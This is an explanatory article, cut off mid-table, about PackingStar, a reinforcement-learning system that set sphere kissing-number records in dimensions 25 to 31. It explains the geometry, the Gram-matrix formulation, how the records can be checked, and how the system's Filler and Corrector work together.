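# PackingStar, the AI system that set kissing number records in dimensions 25 to 31

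## What is the kissing number, and what was known about it?

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can all touch one central sphere of the same size. This problem in discrete geometry remains open in nearly every dimension. PackingStar is an AI system that searches for such arrangements of spheres using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and reward. Ma, Tao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that it had found arrangements with more touching spheres than any known before in every dimension from 25 to 31. The group works at Peking University, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and Fudan University.

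In the plane, exactly six coins can touch a central coin of the same size, and they fit around it with no slack, each touching its two neighbours. Mathematicians write this as K(2) = 6. On a line, where a "ball" is a segment, one ball fits on each side of the central one, so K(1) = 2.

For balls in ordinary space, the kissing number is 12, which is much less obvious. Twelve balls can be placed at the corners of a regular icosahedron, but Pfender and Ziegler (2004), in *Kissing Numbers, Sphere Packings, and Some Unexpected Proofs*, point out that this leaves clearly visible gaps. Seen from the centre, neighbouring balls are about 63.4 degrees apart, though they need only 60 degrees to avoid overlapping. In 1694, Isaac Newton and David Gregory disagreed about whether pushing all twelve to one side could make room for a thirteenth. Kurt Schütte and B. L. van der Waerden proved in 1953 that a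 thirteenth ball cannot fit.

### From balls to unit vectors

We cannot picture balls in more than three dimensions, but the same algebra applies. A point in n-dimensional space is a list of n numbers, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between two points. If every ball has radius 1 and the central ball is centred at the origin, an outer ball touches the central one when its centre is exactly 2 from the origin. Two outer balls do not overlap when their centres are at least 2 apart. Halving all the distances makes each outer ball's centre a unit vector (a vector of length 1), and any two of these vectors must be at least 1 apart.

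The inner product ⟨x, y⟩ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For unit vectors x and y,

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2⟨x, y⟩ = 2 − 2⟨x, y⟩,

and the right-hand side is at least 1 exactly when ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 1/2. The inner product of two unit vectors is also the cosine of the angle between them, so "no overlap" means that every pair of directions is at least 60 degrees apart. A set of unit vectors in which every pair has cosine at most 1/2 is a kissing configuration, and K(n) is the size of the largest one in n dimensions.

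No picture is needed to show that 24 balls can touch one ball in four dimensions. There are 24 vectors with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the other two equal to 0, because there are six ways to choose the nonzero positions and four ways to choose the signs. Each has squared length 2. If two of them share one nonzero position, or none, their inner product is at most 1. If they share both, they differ in at least one sign, and the inner product is 0 or −2. The cosine of the angle between any two is therefore at most 1/2, so balls placed in these 24 directions can all touch the central ball without overlapping.

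### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the gap between them

That calculation shows only that K(4) ≥ 24. Any explicit configuration gives a lower bound like this, which anyone can check by computing the cosines. An upper bound is a proof that no configuration, including those nobody has thought of, can have more than a certain number of vectors. The exact value follows only when the two bounds are equal.

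A configuration can have no room for another vector and still be smaller than the largest possible. In seventeen dimensions, the record was a configuration of 5,346 vectors that John Leech published in 1967. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, checked that it has no hole large enough for another vector. They then used an odd number of minus signs where Leech had used an even number. This produced a different configuration of the same size with room for 384 more vectors, for a total of 5,730.

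Rigidity does not prove that a configuration is the largest possible either. In 16 dimensions, the record of 4,320 has stood since 1959. Takhanov (2026), in *Latin cubes of order 4 and 4320-point quaternionic constructions in R^16*, constructed 4,072,728,621 geometrically different configurations of that size. Each is rigid, meaning that the only continuous motion that keeps the balls from overlapping is a rotation of the whole configuration, but this does not rule out an arrangement of 4,321 balls.

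Mathematicians know the exact kissing number in only six dimensions:

| Dimension | Kissing number | Who proved the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | elementary |
| 2 | 6 | elementary |
| 3 | 12 | Schütte and van der Waerden, 1953 |
| 4 | 24 | Oleg Musin, announced in 2003 |
| 8 | 240 | Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane; independently Vladimir Levenshtein, 1979 |
| 24 | 196,560 | the same, 1979 |

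For everything else, the standard reference is Henry Cohn's *Table of kissing number bounds* (2024), which lists the best lower and upper bounds for dimensions 1 to 48. Cohn and Li reproduce the bounds up to dimension 24. For dimensions 25 to 30, Bockhaus and Glazyrin (2026) print double Cohn's upper bounds in *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers*, to compare them with a related quantity, so halving their figures gives the bounds in Cohn's table. The lower bounds in those dimensions have improved since PackingStar. The figures below for dimensions 25 and 27 come from Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, and the figure for dimension 30 comes from Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*.

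| Dimension | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 44 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 126 | 134 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 306 | 363 | 1.19 |
| 13 | 1,154 | 2,064 | 1.79 |
| 16 | 4,320 | 7,320 | 1.69 |
| 17 | 5,730 | 10,978 | 1.92 |
| 23 | 93,150 | 122,351 | 1.31 |
| 25 | 197,580 | 265,006 | 1.34 |
| 27 | 201,567 | 522,212 | 2.59 |
| 30 | 220,442 | 1,537,707 | 6.98 |

In dimensions 5, 6 and 7, the lower and upper bounds differ by only a handful of spheres. The lower bounds there go back to the nineteenth century, and Takhanov thinks an improvement on any of them would be surprising. Above dimension 24, the gap widens quickly. The upper bound grows by roughly 40 percent with each added dimension, while the lower bound grows by a few percent at most, because the best constructions consist mainly of the 24-dimensional configuration with some extra vectors. In 30 dimensions, the bounds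 are 1.3 million apart. A new record there provides a better construction but very little information about the true value of K(30).

Lower bounds in higher dimensions are also rising. In October 2026, *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39* (Lin, 2026) raised the bounds in seven dimensions. Two weeks later, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (Kamenetsky, 2026) raised them in thirteen more, by between 232 and 159,220 points.

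### Dimensions 8 and 24

The configurations in 8 and 24 dimensions come from lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in which adding or subtracting any two points gives another point of the grid. The shortest nonzero vectors of any lattice form a kissing configuration once they are scaled to length 1. If x and y are two different shortest vectors, then x − y is also a nonzero lattice vector, so it cannot be shorter than they are. In the triangle with sides x, y and x − y, the side opposite the origin is therefore at least as long as the other two, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees.

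Most lattices give poor configurations this way, but the E8 lattice, in eight dimensions, gives 240 vectors. In Pfender and Ziegler's coordinates, 112 of them have two entries equal to ±2 and six zeros, and the other 128 have all eight entries equal to ±1, with an even number of minus signs.

The Leech lattice, in 24 dimensions, has 196,560 shortest vectors. In the usual coordinates each has squared length 32, and they are of three types:

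- 1,104 vectors have two entries equal to ±4 and 22 zeros.
- 97,152 vectors have eight entries equal to ±2, with an even number of minus signs, and 16 zeros. The eight nonzero positions must form one of 759 special sets called octads, any two of which share at most four positions.
- 98,304 vectors have one entry equal to ±3 and 23 entries equal to ±1, in sign patterns that an error-correcting code, the Golay code, prescribes.

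Since the squared length is 32, the kissing condition requires that no two of these vectors have an inner product above 16. Yang and colleagues check the cases by hand. Two vectors of the first type with different nonzero positions overlap in at most one place, which contributes at most 4 × 4 = 16. Two vectors on different octads overlap in at most four places, each contributing at most 2 × 2 = 4, so the total is at most 16. Two vectors on the same octad must differ in at least two signs, so at most six signs agree and the inner product is at most 4 × (6 − 2) = 16. The remaining cases work out similarly, so no inner product exceeds 16, though many equal it.

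Dimensions 8 and 24 are exceptional because an upper bound exactly matches the size of a known configuration. In the early 1970s Philippe Delsarte developed the linear-programming bound, a general method for bounding the size of such configurations from above. It gives exactly 240 in dimension 8 and exactly 196,560 in dimension 24. It helps that the vectors in these configurations meet at very few different angles. The cosines between distinct vectors in E8 are only −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2, and the Leech configuration adds just 1/4 and −1/4. But symmetry and a short list of cosines are not sufficient. The 24 vectors in four dimensions have the same four cosines as E8, yet Delsarte's method cannot get below 25 there, and Musin had to modify it to prove that 24 is the maximum. In most other dimensions the method, even with later refinements, gives a bound well above the size of the best configuration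 anyone has found.

### Gram matrices

Coordinates are not the only way to describe a configuration. One can instead write down the cosine of every pair of vectors in a square table, the Gram matrix. For the six coins, number the directions v1 to v6 in order around the circle, 60 degrees apart:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v1** | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
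| **v2** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| **v3** | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| **v4** | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **v5** | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **v6** | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each diagonal entry is a vector's cosine with itself, which is 1. The off-diagonal entries are all −1, −1/2 or 1/2, and these three values are the hexagon's cosine set. Rotating or reflecting the hexagon doesn't change the table, so the table describes the hexagon's shape but not its orientation.

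Not every symmetric table of numbers comes from real vectors. The matrix of a kissing configuration in n dimensions has ones on the diagonal and entries of at most 1/2 elsewhere, but it also needs two other properties. The first is that its rank is at most n, meaning that all its rows can be made by scaling and adding n of them. In the hexagon, v3 = v2 − v1, so the third row is the second minus the first. The remaining rows also come from the first two, so the rank is 2 and the figure fits in a plane. By contrast, three vectors with all pairwise cosines equal to 1/2 give a matrix of rank 3, so no plane contains them.

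The other property is positive semidefiniteness. The Gram matrix determines the squared length of any weighted sum of the vectors, and a squared length cannot be negative. For example, three unit vectors cannot all point opposite to one another, because a table with cosine −1 for every pair would give v1 + v2 + v3 a squared length of 3 − 6 = −3.

These conditions are also sufficient. Any matrix that meets them is the Gram matrix of a kissing configuration in n dimensions, which is unique up to rotation and reflection. Ma and colleagues rely on this because it lets them search for a table of numbers instead of points in space. The Gram matrix of the Leech configuration has about 38.6 billion entries but only seven different values, including the 1 on the diagonal.

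### Generalized kissing numbers

The limit of 1/2 comes from the geometry of balls touching a central ball, but the definition also works with other limits. The generalized kissing number K(n, α) is the largest number of unit vectors in n dimensions with every pairwise cosine at most α. The ordinary kissing number is K(n, 1/2). A smaller α forces the vectors further apart, so fewer fit.

Ma and colleagues work with α = 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which they call double-, triple- and quadruple-sphere kissing. In the double-sphere case, every ball has radius 1 and touches the same two balls, which also have radius 1 and touch each other. The centre of each such ball is 2 from the centres of those two balls, which are themselves 2 apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, it is therefore √3 from the midpoint between them, in the flat space perpendicular to the line joining them. If the centres of two such balls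 form an angle θ at the midpoint, the squared distance between them is 3(2 − 2 cos θ). This must be at least 4 because the balls can't overlap, so cos θ ≤ 1/3.

The same calculation works around three balls that all touch one another. The squared distance from the middle of the group is then 8/3 instead of 3, and the limit on the cosine drops to 1/4. For four such balls, the squared distance is 5/2 and the limit is 1/5.

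In three-dimensional space, K(2, 1/3) is the maximum number of balls that can touch both balls of a touching pair. The cosine limit of 1/3 corresponds to a minimum angle of about 70.5 degrees, and a full turn has room for only five such angles, so K(2, 1/3) is 5. The vectors lie in a plane, although the balls are in three-dimensional space. In general, K(n, 1/3) concerns balls in n + 1 dimensions, K(n, 1/4) balls in n + 2, and K(n, 1/5) balls in n + 3.

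### Why anyone cares

The kissing problem is of interest partly because of its link to sphere packing, the problem of filling space with equal balls as densely as possible. It is the local version of that problem, since it concerns only the neighbours of one ball. E8 and the Leech lattice solve both problems in dimensions 8 and 24 respectively. Maryna Viazovska proved the packing result for dimension 8, and with four co-authors for dimension 24, in papers published in 2017. The two problems can also have different solutions. Pfender and Ziegler note that in nine dimensions, no lattice packing has balls with more than 272 neighbours, while a non-lattice packing contains balls with 306.

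Kissing numbers are also studied for their use in communication. A set of unit vectors with a minimum angle between them is called a spherical code, and each vector can serve as a signal. A transmitter sends one of the vectors, noise disturbs it, and the receiver picks the vector in the code closest to what arrived. If every two vectors are at least 60 degrees apart, the receiver still picks the right one when noise turns the signal by less than 30 degrees. A code with more vectors at the same minimum angle allows more possible messages with the same protection and signal strength. According to *Sphere packings of dimensions 5 and above (except 8)*, on the reference site codes.se, engineers can get as many dimensions as they want by spreading the data over time slots, frequency bands or, in optical links, polarizations of light.

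This may have limited use in practice. *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, mentions mobile communications and satellite navigation as applications of "similar problems" rather than of the kissing number problem itself. For a given amount of data per dimension, the number of vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. According to codes.se, storing and searching them becomes increasingly impractical unless the arrangement is regular enough to compute its points from a formula.

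The gains are also tiny in engineering terms. PackingStar's largest improvement between dimensions 25 and 31 raised the lower bound in dimension 31 from 232,874 to 238,350. A signal chosen from 232,874 options carries about 17.83 bits of information, and one chosen from 238,350 carries about 17.86. An extra 0.03 bits per 31-dimensional signal would hardly justify redesigning a receiver, so the reasons to care about records in such high dimensions are almost entirely mathematical.

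## What did PackingStar find, and has it been checked?

The table below compares PackingStar's seven kissing number records with the previous records. Two mathematicians outside the team have since used its configurations to build larger ones.

| Dimension | Earlier record | PackingStar | Added | Gain | Gain beyond 196,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 | 0.004% | 1.6% |
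| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 5,476 | 2.4% | 15.1% |

The "Gain" column makes the improvements look smaller than they are, because the Leech configuration already provides the first 196,560 vectors. It is still a kissing configuration in a space of more than 24 dimensions, so K(n) is at least 196,560 for every n above 24. The last column compares only what each record adds to that number. In 25 dimensions, the earlier record exceeded 196,560 by 488 and PackingStar's exceeds it by 496, a gain of 1.6 percent.

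By this measure, the gains are 2 percent or less in every dimension except 29 and 31. The sizes of the new configurations in dimensions 26, 28, 30 and 31 exceed 196,560 by exactly 1, 4, 12 and 21 times 1,990, respectively, which suggests that they share a building block.

A year before PackingStar, Cohn and Li raised the records in dimensions 17 to 21 by 3.5 to 11.8 percent. PackingStar's gains are smaller than that in every dimension as a percentage of all the vectors. Excluding the 196,560 vectors makes its gains in dimensions 29 and 31 comparable to Cohn and Li's.

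Kenz Kallal, Tomoka Kan and Eric Wang published the previous records in dimensions 25 to 31 in 2017. According to Takhanov and Yun, the three found larger suitable subsets of the Leech lattice's shortest vectors and improved the choice of non-overlapping subsets. These seven records had stood for eight years when PackingStar broke them, so Ma and colleagues are wrong to include them when they write that the bounds it improved had held for decades.

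### Results that are not kissing records

In 13 dimensions, PackingStar found a configuration of 1,146 vectors. This is below the overall kissing number record of 1,154, but it is a record among rational configurations, in which every pairwise cosine is a fraction of whole numbers. The previous best rational configuration, from 1971, had 1,130 vectors.

Ma and colleagues also ran PackingStar with stricter limits on the cosine. The table below lists four of the resulting arrangements, along with the rational one. The third column shows what each stricter limit means for the balls.

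| Dimension and limit | Vectors | Meaning | Cosines that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, limit 1/2, rational only | 1,146 (earlier best: 1,130) | balls in 13 dimensions touching one ball | −1, −3/4, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4, 1/2 |
| 12, limit 1/4 | 81 | balls in 14 dimensions touching the same three balls | −1/2, −1/8, 1/4 |
| 20, limit 1/4 | 405 | balls in 22 dimensions touching the same three balls | −1/2, −1/8, 1/4 |
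| 21, limit 1/4 | 567 | balls in 23 dimensions touching the same three balls | −1/2, −1/8, 1/4 |
| 22, limit 1/5 | 352 | balls in 25 dimensions touching the same four balls | −1, −1/5, 1/5 |

For the last four, the team proved that no larger arrangement exists with the same short list of cosines. An arrangement that uses other cosines below the limit could still be larger.

People derived one further arrangement, in 78 dimensions, from PackingStar's data. Ma and colleagues also announce the first explicit spherical code that realizes Fi22, one of the 26 exceptional finite groups called sporadic groups. The arrangement and the code are probably connected, since 78 is the smallest number of dimensions in which Fi22 can act as a group of rotations without leaving every point fixed.

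PackingStar also produced thousands of new configurations in dimension 14 and others, but these do not contain more points than the best known ones. Finding so many is not unusual. Takhanov and Yun had earlier obtained 1,579 arrangements of 840 points in 12 dimensions, all distinct up to rotation and reflection. The record there rose only when they and Assylbekov constructed an arrangement of 841 points.

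### From the first version to the latest

Ma and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint on 17 November 2025. It already included the seven kissing records, the rational result in 13 dimensions and the thousands of new configurations. The team acknowledged that PackingStar could not prove any of the new configurations optimal, and left further implementation details for a later version.

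The preprint had reached its third version by early February 2026, and news coverage followed in mid-February. So the seven records and the 13-dimensional result were about three months old when most people first heard of them.

A much longer version appeared later in 2026. Ma and colleagues count 15 improved bounds in it, but that total includes generalized kissing numbers, and only seven of the 15 are records for K(n). The longer version also has the optimality proofs that the first version lacked. In a new experiment, the team removed the Corrector, the part of PackingStar that deletes badly chosen vectors, and got weaker results on all nine problems they tried.

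In 2025, the team presented PackingStar mainly as a way to find larger configurations. In the later version, they focused more on collecting many configurations of the same size and comparing them to see which structures recur across dimensions. They also write that the findings directly inspired later breakthroughs by mathematicians.

### How to check a record

Checking a record requires only the list of vectors, not access to PackingStar. For the record in 31 dimensions, a program confirms that the list has 238,350 vectors with 31 coordinates each, that every vector has length 1, and that no two have a cosine above 1/2. The cosine test also catches duplicates, because a vector's cosine with its copy is 1.

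There are about 28.4 billion pairs to test, and each cosine takes 31 multiplications, for a total of a little under 900 billion. An ordinary computer can do that in minutes. The program can store just the 7.4 million coordinates and compute each cosine when it needs it, so it doesn't have to store the full Gram matrix, which would have 56.8 billion entries.

Rounding is the main difficulty. Balls that touch have a cosine of exactly 1/2. In the Leech configuration, each outer ball touches 4,600 others, which makes about 452 million touching pairs. A computer that rounds to 16 digits may get a result just above 1/2 for a touching pair, so it cannot distinguish balls that touch from balls that overlap slightly.

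Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors. The usual coordinates of the Leech vectors are whole numbers, so their inner products need no rounding. Tilting vectors into extra dimensions can introduce square roots, but a program can keep these as symbols instead of rounding them to decimals.

The Gram matrix alone is enough to check a rational configuration exactly. The 1,146 vectors in 13 dimensions form 656,085 pairs, and all their cosines are multiples of 1/4, so it is easy to check whether any exceeds 1/2. Whether vectors with these cosines exist in 13 dimensions is less obvious. One way to prove that they do is to pick 13 that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Let B be the 13-by-13 table of their cosines. If B is positive definite (every weighted sum of the 13 vectors has positive squared length, unless all the weights are zero), 13 vectors with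 those cosines exist.

Any other vector in the space is fixed by its cosines with those 13. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the rows of 13 cosines for vectors i and j, the cosine between i and j has to be

rᵢ B⁻¹ rⱼᵀ,

where B⁻¹ is the inverse of B and ᵀ turns a row into a column. The checker compares this number with the entry in the Gram matrix for every pair, and also for each vector with itself, where the result must be 1. Every number in the calculation is a fraction, so nothing needs rounding. If all the entries agree, the configuration exists.

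### The standard tables

The seven kissing records belong in Cohn's table of kissing number bounds. The four arrangements with stricter limits are small enough for his *Table of spherical codes* (Cohn, 2024), which lists the best arrangements he knows of with up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions. The kissing records have far too many points for that second table, and the 78-dimensional arrangement has too many dimensions.

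The table of spherical codes works the other way round from a table of kissing numbers. Instead of fixing the smallest allowed angle, Cohn fixes the number of points and gives the lowest value that anyone has achieved for the largest cosine between two of them. A web copy of the table, *Using https spherical codes*, has these values for three dimensions:

| Points | Largest cosine |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.333333333334 |
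| 10 | 0.404394325217 |
| 12 | 0.447213595500 |
| 13 | 0.542636486830 |

Mathematicians have proved all four of these optimal. K(3) = 12 because twelve is the largest number of points whose cosines can all stay below 1/2. K(3, 1/3) = 9 because ten points force a cosine above 0.40. The exact value for nine points is 1/3, but rounding makes the printed decimal slightly larger, so a program that compared the two would wrongly reject the arrangement.

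Each entry on *Using https spherical codes* links to the coordinates, and anyone can upload an improvement. Cohn left out two published records, both from a 2001 book by Thomas Ericson and Victor Zinoviev, because their construction for 80 points in seven dimensions describes only 78 and he could not get their construction for 1,024 points in 16 dimensions to work. Most of the listed codes come from numerical optimization, and only some are marked as proven optimal.

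A table of the best kissing numbers also drops a record once someone beats it, and others have already beaten PackingStar's. Takhanov and Yun obtained some of their new bounds by applying a procedure to PackingStar's configurations. This is better evidence that the configurations are valid than a citation would be, because if any two of the vectors they kept were too close together, their own result would be invalid too.

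## How does PackingStar turn the problem into a game?

PackingStar builds the table of cosines, called the Gram matrix, instead of placing spheres in space. One part of the program, the Filler, adds vectors to the table, one row and column at a time. Another part, the Corrector, deletes some of them so that the Filler can try again. They repeat this until the table stops growing.

A table always comes from real vectors if it has ones on the diagonal, has no other entry above the limit α, is positive semidefinite and has rank at most n. This is because every positive semidefinite matrix G of rank r equals XXᵀ for some matrix X with r columns. Each entry of XXᵀ is the inner product of two rows of X, so those rows are the vectors.

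For two touching coins, G has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). One possible X has rows (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2), which include a square root even though the entries of G are all whole numbers or halves.

### Finding the allowed cosines

An entry could be any number from −1 to α, which leaves infinitely many tables to search. Ma and colleagues restrict the entries to a small cosine set, because large kissing configurations often have only a few different cosines. When they don't know the right values in advance, they first run a simulation, which does use coordinates.

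The simulation starts with at least n − 1 unit vectors in n dimensions. It picks n − 1 of them and solves for a new unit vector x whose cosine with each is exactly 1/2, so that the new sphere touches all the chosen ones. This gives n − 1 linear equations in n unknowns. If the chosen vectors are linearly independent, the solutions form a line, which meets the unit sphere in at most two points, so there are at most two new positions. The simulation repeats this for every choice of n − 1 vectors.

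In the plane, n − 1 is 1. A coin at 0 degrees leads to coins at 60 and 300 degrees, which lead to coins at 120 and 240 degrees. The last coin goes at 180 degrees. The only cosines that occur are −1, −1/2 and 1/2.

In three dimensions, two touching balls leave two positions for a third ball that touches both of them and the central ball. These positions are on opposite sides of the pair, and the cosine between them is −1/3. Yet one of the standard arrangements of twelve balls, whose vectors have two coordinates equal to ±1 and one equal to 0 before scaling, contains only the cosines −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2. A single local choice can produce a value that a good arrangement need not contain, so the simulation has to grow many arrangements and check which values recur.

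The simulation uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which sphere to add next. This method tries many continuations, returns more often to those that led to a large number of spheres, and occasionally samples the neglected ones. When no more spheres fit, the program records the cosine for every pair of spheres. It repeats the process until the frequencies of the cosines settle on a short list of values.

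This procedure is inherently biased toward arrangements with many contacts. In the icosahedral arrangement of twelve balls, no two outer balls touch, and the cosines other than −1 are ±1/√5. The simulation could not produce those values, because every ball it adds touches n − 1 others. The number of choices also grows very fast. With 100 vectors in 13 dimensions, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to pick twelve.

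### One move by the Filler

Suppose the table already contains n linearly independent vectors b₁, …, bₙ. Ma and colleagues call these the core. Let G be the core's own n-by-n table of cosines. Any further vector v in the space is a weighted sum c₁b₁ + … + cₙbₙ. If g is the column of its cosines with the n core vectors, then g = Gc, so the weights are c = G⁻¹g. The squared length of v is cᵀGc, which works out to gᵀG⁻¹g. Since v must have length 1, the Filler can only use columns for which

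gᵀG⁻¹g = 1.

Once the Filler has chosen those n entries, the remaining ones are determined. If r is the row of cosines between the core and another vector w already in the table, the cosine between w and v must be rG⁻¹g, by the same formula used to check a rational configuration. The Filler computes this cosine for every such w and rejects the candidate if any result is not allowed.

The rule is slightly different before the core is complete, when the table has fewer than n vectors. Each new vector must then point partly outside the space spanned by the earlier ones. If G now stands for the whole table so far, this means gᵀG⁻¹g must be less than 1. The difference from 1 is the squared length of the new vector's component perpendicular to that space.

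Ma and colleagues draw the cosines with the core from a set C₁ and require the forced cosines to lie in a second set, C₂, which can be the same as C₁ or contain every number up to 1/2. An optional third constraint limits the candidates further. For dimensions 25 to 31, the game used vectors of the 24-dimensional Leech lattice, with the cosines −1, −1/4, 0 and 1/4. Four values in 24 positions give about 281 trillion possible columns, but the third constraint admits only the lattice's 196,560 shortest vectors, so the game amounts to choosing a good subset from a known list.

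The condition on g is older than PackingStar. In *A note on five dimensional kissing arrangements*, Szöllősi (2023) fixed a basis and a finite set of inner products, listed every vector that satisfied the same equation, and used a computer to find the largest subset without overlaps. Ma and colleagues cite the note for a similar idea of a cosine set but describe their own use of it as fundamentally different because it relies only on cosines. The algebra is the same in both, but PackingStar tries many different cores and learns which partial tables to extend, whereas Szöllősi had a list short enough to solve the selection problem completely.

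A vector's n cosines with the core determine it completely, so they serve as coordinates, measured against the core instead of perpendicular axes. The contrast between cosines and coordinates is therefore less sharp than Ma and colleagues suggest. The Corrector's neural network takes only these n columns of cosines as input. For 1,146 vectors in 13 dimensions, that is 14,898 numbers instead of the full table's 1.3 million. Each of these numbers can take only a few values, which is what matters for the search.

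### The hexagon, worked in full

In the plane, the core has two vectors. Let v1 and v2 have cosine 1/2, and let the cosine set be {−1, −1/2, 1/2}. A new vector has cosine a with v1 and b with v2. The inverse of the core's table has rows (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3), so the length condition is

(4/3)(a² + b² − ab) = 1, or a² + b² − ab = 3/4.

There are three choices for a and three for b. The names in the last column follow the order around the hexagon, with v1 at 0 degrees and v2 at 60.

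| a | b | a² + b² − ab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | too large |
| −1 | −1/2 | 3/4 | v4, at 180 degrees |
| −1 | 1/2 | 7/4 | too large |
| −1/2 | −1 | 3/4 | v5, at 240 degrees |
| −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 | too small |
| −1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | v3, at 120 degrees |
| 1/2 | −1 | 7/4 | too large |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/4 | v6, at 300 degrees |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | too small |

Four of the nine pairs give a vector in the plane. If the value is too large, no vector has those two cosines in any number of dimensions. If it is too small, the vector exists but lies outside the plane. For instance, the pair (1/2, 1/2) describes a ball resting in the hollow between two touching balls, an arrangement that needs a third dimension.

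The Filler still has to check the new vectors against one another. Suppose it adds v3 first and then considers v4. The weights for v4 are G⁻¹g = (−1, 0), so v4 is −v1. Its cosine with v3 is therefore (−1/2)(−1) + (1/2)(0) = 1/2, which is allowed. Similarly, v5 is −v2 and v6 is v1 − v2, and all the remaining cosines are also allowed. The Filler can add the four vectors in any order. It ends with the hexagon's six-row table and no candidates left, without needing any angles or coordinates.

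### The Corrector's move

In larger problems, the candidates usually exclude one another, and an early choice can block several better ones. This happens even in the plane if the cosine set also contains 0 and −√3/2. With the same core at 0 and 60 degrees, the seven multiples of 30 degrees from 120 to 300 now satisfy the length condition. If the Filler takes 150, 210 and 270, it has placed five coins and has no room for a sixth, even though six can fit.

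The Corrector moves by choosing which rows to keep and deleting the others, along with the matching columns. Removing spheres can't cause an overlap, so the smaller table is still valid and the Filler can continue from it. In the example, the Corrector could delete the coins at 150, 210 and 270 degrees, and the Filler could then place coins at 120, 180, 240 and 300. Deleting only the coin at 210 wouldn't help, because no other position fits between its neighbours. The Corrector uses a trained neural network for the hard part, which is recognising which vectors are jointly in the way.

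The Corrector can only remove whole vectors, and it always keeps the core. Ma and colleagues describe it as correcting "suboptimal" entries, but it can't change individual cosines, because the core determines all the cosines outside it. The Corrector therefore can't repair a bad core. For example, if the core consists of two coins at right angles, at most five coins fit around the centre, whatever happens to the rest. The Filler's tree search has to find a better core.

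In the implementation, each episode has a fixed number of rounds in which the Corrector deletes and the Filler refills. For each refill, the Filler tries several random completions and keeps the largest, so that one unlucky completion doesn't make a good deletion look bad.

The two players cooperate to maximize a shared reward, the number of rows in the final table, which is the number of spheres. Game theory covers cooperation as well as contests, so the term "game" is correct, but neither player tries to beat the other as in chess or Go. One could equally call PackingStar a search that alternates between building and pruning.

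### Cutting finished tables into seeds

When a game ends, PackingStar cuts the finished table into blocks and uses them as starting positions for new games. It counts how often each cosine occurs in each row, ignoring the diagonal, and groups rows with the same counts. It then repeats the count inside each group, using only the cosines between the group's members, and splits the group again if the counts differ. It stops when the rows within every group have the same counts.

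In the table for the five coins at 0, 60, 150, 210 and 270 degrees, the rows for 0 and 60 both contain 1/2 once, 0 once and −√3/2 twice. The rows for 150 and 270 also contain the same values as each other, and the row for 210 matches no other row. The table therefore splits into a touching pair, a pair 120 degrees apart and a single coin. A new game that starts from either pair can reach the hexagon, so a failed game can still supply a useful start. The hexagon doesn't split, because each of its rows contains −1 once and −1/2 and 1/2 twice each.

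For each block, the program computes the rank, which is the number of dimensions the block spans, and moves a set of independent vectors to the front to serve as a core. It then stores the block in a bank of seeds. A block usually starts the next game in its own dimension, but it can also start one in a higher dimension. According to Ma and colleagues, the arrangement of 81 vectors in 12 dimensions seeded the searches that found 405 vectors in 20 dimensions and 567 in 21.

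With seeding, the Filler doesn't have to rediscover a good structure at the start of every game. Seeding also steers later games toward patterns found in earlier ones. This helps if the best arrangements in different dimensions share parts, as many known ones do, but it is less useful in a dimension whose best arrangement is unlike those in nearby dimensions.

### What a fixed cosine set gains and what it excludes

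With a finite cosine set, the Filler has a finite number of moves. In 13 dimensions, a set of seven values allows about 97 billion columns of core cosines for any given core, whereas a search over coordinates would have a continuum of positions at every step. The Filler can still build any arrangement whose cosines all belong to the set and whose vectors span the space, by starting with n independent vectors from the arrangement and adding the others one by one.

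Allowing only a few cosine values also helps keep the results exact, because rounding errors matter less. If the largest permitted cosines are 1/4 and 1/2, a computed 0.4999999 almost certainly stands for 1/2.

A drawback of restricting the cosines is that a game can end while there is still room for more spheres. In the plane, with only −1 and −1/2 in the cosine set, the Filler has no legal move after placing three coins 120 degrees apart. Three more coins would fit in the gaps, but they would have cosine 1/2 with their neighbours, which isn't in the set. Ma and colleagues call a configuration "extremal" if no vector can join it without introducing a cosine from outside the chosen set, which is a weaker condition than having no room for another sphere.

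Five dimensions offer a less artificial case. The best known configurations there have 40 vectors, and *Variations on five-dimensional sphere packings* (2024) describes four that differ by more than a rotation or reflection. Szöllősi lists the cosines of three of them:

| Configuration of 40 vectors | Cosines between distinct vectors |
|---|---|
| The classical one, D5 | −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 |
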